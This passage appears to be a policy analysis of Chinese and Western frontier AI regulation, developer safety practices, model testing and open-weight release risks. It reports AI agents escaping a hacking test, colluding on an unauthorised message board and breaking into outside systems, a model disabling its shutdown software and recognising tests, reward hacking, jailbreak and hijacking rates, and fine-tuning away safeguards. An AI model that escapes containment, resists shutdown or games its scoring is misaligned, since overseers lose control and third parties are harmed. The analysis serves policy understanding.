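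The framework is nevertheless probably more than a show for foreigners. Although it comes with an official English translation, Sheehan and Singer think TC260 writes mainly for Chinese officials and developers. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. It is less clear whether anyone follows the framework. After the release of 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for back doors in open-source components. His remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report.

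### From guidance to law

Advice from the framework can become binding. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States, where NIST published a comparable voluntary framework in January 2023. But labelling was an easy place to start because companies already know how to do it. Rules to stop a model escaping would be harder to set, because nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will escape.

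China may regulate AI agents next. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. It could do more about loss of control than anything in the 2023 measures, depending on the final text.

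China's revision of its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 did less. It added an article on AI in which the state promises to support research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, but, as AI Safety in China points out, the article gives developers no new duties.

TC260 had issued guidelines for AI emergencies a month earlier. They sort incidents into three types (harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks) and four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, suspend or retrain them when something goes wrong, and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidelines touch only briefly on AI-driven hacking and do not mention loss of control, although a company that has practised shutting down a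 model after a data leak would be better prepared to shut one down in a more serious emergency. A separate, binding rule on cybersecurity incidents gives ordinary network operators at most four hours to report a serious one. That rule would cover an AI attack on a Chinese network, but not a model that deceived its testers.

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and two groups of scholars have written model laws of their own. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one group, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. AI Safety in China reports that he bases this on warnings from leading scientists that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. The power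 would go further than the filing system, because the government could intervene while a company was still training a model. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, but he gave no timetable.

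One reason for the slow pace may be that some influential officials consider loss of control a distant problem. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked institute that tests models, published a report on AI safety that ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. The report gives loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it judges this risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking would be sensible if the estimate of likelihood were right, but it gives little protection if the danger arrives earlier than expected. The report appeared eight months before OpenAI's agents escaped, and TC260's latest framework suggests that official thinking has changed since then.

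The same institute took hacking more seriously, testing 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Chinese evaluators can evidently test for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't yet require developers to pass such tests.

### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

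CnAISDA, which began work in February 2025, is an association of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks. Its leading figures, according to the Carnegie Endowment, include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its main task has been to represent China in international discussions of AI safety.

The association has no legal power to demand access to a model, order tests or delay a release. After the association launched, AI Safety in China wrote that critical questions remained about its role inside China, its relationship with the government and its ability to test models. In September 2025, Geopolitechs expected the new Shanghai-based cooperation organisation, WAICO, to take over as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

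CnAISDA's British and American counterparts, UK AISI and CAISI, can't block a release either and depend largely on developers' cooperation. But they are part of their governments and test frontier models themselves, as UK AISI did with Kimi K3. If a Western government wanted to compare test results with China, the CAC's examiners or the institute that tested the coding models might be more useful partners than CnAISDA.

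### Western rules on frontier models

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese companies. Its strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market.

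A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the same four.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper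 explains that he and his colleagues at Harvard took similar thresholds from frontier AI laws for a study of AI-enabled terrorism.

Under SB 53 a developer must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a written policy on how it tests for these dangers and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has marked which parts of a safety framework come from the European code and which from SB 53, so developers can write one document for both.

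Unlike China's filing system, SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, before any customer has access. In principle, the summaries cover the danger that a model escapes during testing. But the state learns only what the developer notices and chooses to describe, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies this large.

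New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The United States has no comparable federal law. The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* describes a voluntary federal scheme in which developers can submit a frontier model for government review before launch. In September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

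| | Binding? | Catastrophic risks named | Tests before release | Incident reporting | Penalties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Yes | None directly; terrorism and violence as forbidden content | Company tests answers, then CAC does | Illegal content; cyber incidents under a separate rule | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws | Active, mainly over content and unfiled services |
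| TC260's framework | No | Loss of control, hacking, weapons of mass destruction | Recommended | Recommended | None | Regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| EU AI Act and code | Act yes, code no | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Mostly by the developer | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control | By the developer, which publishes a summary | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, since January 2026 |
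| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |

The Western laws name the relevant dangers but rely on companies to test for them. A developer that didn't want to find a problem could choose an easy test. Europe's code makes that harder by calling for outside evaluators in many cases, while California relies mainly on publicity, fines and protection for whistleblowers. The laws are also too new for there to be much evidence of how well they work.

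China has a longer enforcement record. The CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. The campaign's targets included services that had skipped the filing procedure and tools for making fake nude images. Chinese companies have good reason to take the CAC seriously, but the campaign's announced targets did not include weapons capabilities or loss of control.

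### Is Chinese regulation more lenient than it looks?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that many Westerners misread China's AI rules as restrictive. She thinks the 2023 measures and various local laws offer the Chinese public little protection, and mainly serve to signal that the government supports the industry and to coordinate the organisations that help it grow. This leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but she warns that regulation could fall so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow.

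The history of the 2023 measures supports her. The CAC's draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version only requires companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and leaves fines to other laws. The exemption for research and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law, which imposes no duties, also fit her account. Censorship is the main exception, since Chinese developers must pass demanding tests of political content.

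The reply to Zhang is that written rules are a poor guide to what Chinese regulators can do. In 2021 the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares started trading in New York, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Officials can also summon executives for a private talk, and a company that needs their goodwill may follow non-binding guidance. If China's leaders came to fear a particular model, they could probably stop its public service within days, without the court case that an American agency might face.

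Zhang describes this pattern in her own book, *High Wire*, in which Chinese technology regulation swings between lax oversight and abrupt crackdowns, so she and her critics agree about much of the evidence. They differ over how much safety a sudden intervention can provide. It worked against Didi because regulators could still punish the company and have its app removed from stores. An AI catastrophe might leave them no time to react unless they had already tested for the danger, and Wang's remarks suggest that such testing is still patchy. Private orders also leave little public record, so people outside China may never learn whether officials delayed a model because it could hack a power grid or because of its answers about Taiwan.

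## Are Chinese AI developers less careful than Western ones?

Judging by the evidence outsiders can check, the leading Chinese developers are less careful about misuse than the best American ones. They appear to publish less about safety, and their models help with dangerous tasks more readily. But the most serious known failures to contain AI agents happened at American companies, and people outside China have little way to tell whether Chinese companies have had similar ones.

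### What developers promise

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a general safety pledge in December 2024, and a group of 13 signed commitments on the safety of agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. It also reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. DeepSeek says that it assesses its models for safety, has testers attack them and uses safety data in training. It advises people who build agents to restrict what the agents may do and to require human approval for significant operations. Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, while Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. None of these three companies' policies, as described in Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, specifies a capability so dangerous that the company would stop a release.

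China has a frontier safety framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote and which is now in version 2.0. It sets "red lines", outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The lines cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, much the same dangers as in the European code of practice. The laboratory's tests also resemble Western ones. It used UK AISI's testing software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* However, the laboratory is a research institution, and its framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

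In November 2026 Zhipu, a major commercial developer, put its name to a similar framework. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted the Shanghai framework to models with public weights. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Zhipu. The contributors want developers of open-weight models to act at a lower level of capability, because many of the usual protections depend on the developer controlling access. Developers would set that level by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what those people could do with it, and how well society could cope. A hacking ability that is tolerable behind a company's own filters might then be too dangerous to publish.

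Tse and colleagues admit they have not resolved every tension between openness and safety. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. The framework is guidance for developers in general, so it will mean more once Zhipu has visibly changed a release because of it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing a safety framework for it. It was somewhat more cautious in August, when it announced GLM-5.3 before making the weights public (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

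American safety promises are more specific than most Chinese ones, but they have not proved very durable. The main American developers publish their own frameworks, and California now requires the largest of them to follow what they publish, but a company can still rewrite its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Even the China Media Project, which is very sceptical of Chinese safety claims, says in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that many frontier companies have abandoned promises they made at international summits.

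### What they publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It looked for specific safety results for a named model, such as how often the model gave harmful answers, and ignored general statements that a company had tested its work. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 releases had such a result, nine of them by launch.

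The percentage probably makes Chinese developers look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship and then released nine variants would score one in ten. The total also includes 116 research models and some releases that predate ChatGPT. This helps explain how Concordia could find that five of ten leading companies had reported some safety results within a year. SemiAnalysis warned readers against ranking companies by these percentages or assuming that a company without a published result had done no tests. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, who publish detailed reports on some major models but might also score badly on minor ones.

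It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This is harder to explain away, because a thorough report on a single model would have been enough to avoid the criticism.

Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, discussed safety in their stock market listing documents, which may give investors information that wasn't public before. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these documents as a new source on how developers present safety. But what a company tells investors about its risks doesn't replace test results.

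### How the models behave when others test them

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing body, found the widest measured gap when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

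CAISI has a stake in such results, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek report made clear that "American AI dominates". Politics can also affect the timing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results were held up for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do.

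Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. According to Lingua Sinica, DeepSeek's own technical papers also show its model being jailbroken up to three times as often as equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba, which is also Chinese, did better than DeepSeek in that comparison, but the China Media Project got dangerous instructions out of an Alibaba chatbot with a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before.

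Zhipu did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, although CAISI measured only how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. The model's main weakness was requests that didn't sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on flaws in browser software.

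SaferAI, a non-profit, got a harsher result for GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. Differences in how the requests were worded probably explain why CAISI's result was different, since CAISI also saw no refusals when it gave the model practical tasks without a stated bad purpose. SaferAI also takes a position on open weights, and its Henry Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

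CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. Zhipu's own service, which CAISI did not test, may also have filters. The comparison is a fair measure of what a criminal could obtain, because criminals can download the weights too, but it is a less fair measure of how much effort Zhipu puts into safety.

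*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. But the testers had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test does not show how well American safeguards would have done. Moonshot has since had to review its safeguards because, according to Mint, researchers got its Kimi agents to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

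UK AISI had similar experiences with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly hindered its tests. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Not every American developer has Anthropic's safeguards. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web notes that a company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, but this advantage of closed release doesn't show that xAI or Google took more care in the first place.

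Chinese testers find serious weaknesses too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which rated two of 15 coding models high-risk in 2025, also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not name the model, and it anonymises most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies register for the tests and receive certificates, so the institute has a reason not to embarrass them. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, according to AI Safety in China. In early results, agents that run on people's own devices produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

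Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests, because Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July. Concordia calls the platform an independent evaluation, but it has also written frameworks with two Chinese developers and needs their cooperation for that work.

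Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, has less obvious ties to the company it tested. In October 2026 it ran 34 tests on an agent that used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including one that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautions in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The published figures include no American model, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would have done better.

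Researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai and other institutions did include American models in *A Safety Report*. Although the researchers had no interest in promoting American AI, American models also took the top two places on their standard safety benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with an average safe rate of 91.59%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%.

### How much safety research China does

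China has more expertise in AI safety than its models' safeguards suggest. Concordia's Spring 2024 report counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. It identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of these papers. The most common subject was alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Some researchers were testing whether models would seek power or help with chemical and biological harm, but few were trying to explain what happens inside frontier models.

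These counts are old, and the field has grown since. By early 2026 Chinese researchers were also publishing on deception by agents and on automated attacks to find models' flaws. The counts also show little about how careful companies are, because most of the 11 groups belonged to universities, with exceptions such as ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia counted only papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, so its figures don't give China's share of the world's safety research.

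A lack of money may be the main obstacle to AI safety work in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work there has almost no funding, though the country has hundreds of billionaires. Under a 2016 law, charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the party's leadership. The author, who used to live in Beijing, met many talented people there who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time but had nowhere to do it outside a poorly funded doctoral track and a handful of jobs.

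If that is right, it helps explain the weaker safeguards. Outside groups such as METR and Far.ai look for faults that American developers have missed or would rather not publicise. China has few such groups (Fangcun is one), so much of the criticism comes from CAICT and foreigners.

### The incidents at American laboratories

American developers have done worse at keeping their own agents under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured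 tests, the first in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Careful decisions about public release would not have prevented the break-ins during tests. Anthropic's models began breaking into other organisations' systems in April, the same month the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A company can have the best safeguards against misuse by customers and still fail to contain the agents it is testing.

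The two companies told the public what had happened, though not always quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic announced its break-ins about three months after the first one, and Australians learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had entered their health insurance portal in June. But OpenAI then published a technical report, and METR published a separate investigation. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no federal law required the companies to inform the public.

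### Why so few Chinese incidents are known

Colville, who now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looked for similar cases in Chinese developers' technical papers. He found agents that had aggressively used network access their test environments already allowed, and in some cases had crashed a company's internal systems. No paper reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in someone else's systems.

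The papers show that Chinese models share a problem that OpenAI identified as a main cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. Colville calls it reward hacking, which happens when an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Alibaba's Qwen team described it in June 2026 as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". So there is little reason to think Chinese agents are safe by nature.

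There is also little evidence that Chinese companies contain their agents better. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of some new models, which should lower the danger if one escapes. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British government test environment. That happened on British computers, so it isn't evidence about Moonshot's own precautions.

Weaker models probably explain part of the difference. CAISI estimates that American models are roughly eight months ahead in overall capability, and UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. In the joint test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The American models also ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 browser tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in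 none. An agent needs skills like these to break into another company. If Anthropic's first break-ins happened in April 2026 and Chinese models are four to eight months behind, Chinese companies should start to have similar incidents between August and December 2026.

Chinese developers may also run fewer of the tests in which these accidents happen. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins took place during hacking evaluations, and a company that never asks an agent to hack has fewer chances to lose control of one. If so, the lack of incidents would partly reflect too little testing. This is speculative, since Chinese companies could be running such tests without publishing them.

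The difference best supported by direct evidence is that Chinese developers disclose less. Colville says many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu briefly kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already known. It then removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, thinks China takes AI risk seriously. Even so, Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19.

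If a Chinese company's agent crashed the company's own servers, the company could probably hide it, and the authorities could keep quiet about damage to a Chinese network. An attack on a foreign company would be harder to hide, because the victim could announce it, as Hugging Face did. No comparable attack abroad by a Chinese agent is known, which is some evidence that none has happened yet. But the evidence is weak, because a victim may not know whose agent got in, and even OpenAI took about a week to recognise its own.

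## Do China's open-weight models make catastrophe more likely?

They probably do, mainly by giving more people the means to carry out serious cyberattacks. The added risk so far looks modest, because few attackers have the skill and computing power to make full use of the best open models. It would be far larger if a developer published a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, since nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

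### Why nobody can take back a release

A company can control a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and the results of that training are stored in the weights. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, until it no longer refuses. Özcan and colleagues say this takes little money or effort. They also cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Any separate filters on the developer's servers aren't included in the download.

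Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly put them to military purposes anyway.

It is also very hard to see what people do with their copies. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said an attacker could run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". If the same attacker used ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably notice and ban them. Chinese scholars worry about this too. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern in May 2026 at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court.

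### The case for publishing weights

Some benefits of openness reduce the risk of catastrophe. Openness makes outside scrutiny easier. CAISI, for example, could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Zhipu's permission. But most developers keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can't reproduce a model. And if outsiders find a dangerous flaw, they can't repair the copies already in use.

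Open models can also help defenders. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. Investigators have to examine attack code and retrace an intruder's steps, which automatic filters can misclassify as planning an attack. The case is a good argument against relying only on closed models with strict filters, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, since an American developer could have given a vetted victim a less restricted model. Hugging Face also has an interest in the reputation of open models, because it is the main site where developers publish them.

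Open models also give poorer countries access to AI that their companies and universities can adapt without a foreign developer's approval. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, and people in Africa and Latin America have adopted the Chinese models quickly. Özcan and colleagues think the economic benefits are probably real but say there is little direct evidence of their size.

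Finally, open weights make it harder for a few companies or one government to control the technology. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could have done that to a hospital or a government running its own copy of an open model, or to a criminal gang running one.

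### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Zhipu's description of the model says these abilities developed faster than expected. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, but was apparently surprised by how well this worked.

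In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 found known flaws about as well as the best American models but was worse at turning them into working attacks. Given six hours, it completed 130 attack-building tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 247 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) cautions that these results are not an independent certification. However, NIST also rates the model's hacking ability highly.

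Zhipu said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It also set up a trusted-access tier that let selected security partners use the model's more sensitive abilities in controlled environments. Maintainers of open-source software could ask to have a GLM model scan their code. Zhipu said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights (quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). This was a useful precedent, because a company that has described its weights as risky will find it harder to publish a more dangerous model without explanation.

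The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Zhipu's licence requires some large companies that offer the model to customers to pass a Zhipu security review, but this would not stop a criminal with a private copy. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The delay gave defenders a two-week head start, which is very little time to repair more than 2,400 flaws.

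### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

A month earlier, on 16 July 2026, Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for building website interfaces, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

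The day after the launch, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets the speech as showing that Xi wants both openness and control, and that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. He disagrees with people who took it as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risks. He points out that Xi also asked for greater awareness of risk, for "security and controllability", and for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models.

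Openness has served China well so far. Developers on Hugging Face have made more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, and Webster thinks people who build on Qwen may also buy Alibaba's cloud services. Zhipu's head of product, Li Zixuan, says openness is the only way for his company to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". (An API is a connection through which customers use a model on the developer's servers.)

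American chip restrictions are another reason Chinese companies publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company that publishes its weights doesn't have to serve every user from its own scarce chips, and outside developers improve the model for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to the model. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports Zhipu's claim that it served this smaller open model entirely on Chinese chips.

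Open models also improve China's standing in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries joined WAICO as founding members, and China promises to narrow the gap in AI through the organization. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. If he is right, the models would replace some of these countries' dependence on American companies with Chinese influence.

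Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open releases, because the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself might, particularly if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad and drew recriminations like those that followed COVID-19. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also persuade Beijing, though officials could respond with stricter training rules instead of a ban on open releases. Chinese experts have told him that American developers will probably meet new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. This assumes that the Americans notice the danger and disclose it before a Chinese company uploads an equivalent model.

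### Tiered governance and export controls

Several Chinese scholars want to regulate open models by how dangerous they are, an approach called tiered governance. Under a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, developers would only have to file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security. Huang Li wants to ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Applied strictly, that rule would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3.

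Officials have been moving in the same direction as these scholars' proposals. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in July that officials were discussing limits with Chinese AI companies, possibly on both open and closed models. Yuyuan Tantian explained the tiered approach to a general audience later that month.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export some of these and would need a licence for others. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal, but exporters already have to register transfers of anything on it.

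The proposed ban on attack tools covers AI that can write malicious code and evade detection. The criteria also include escaping from sealed test environments and self-replication, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
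- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

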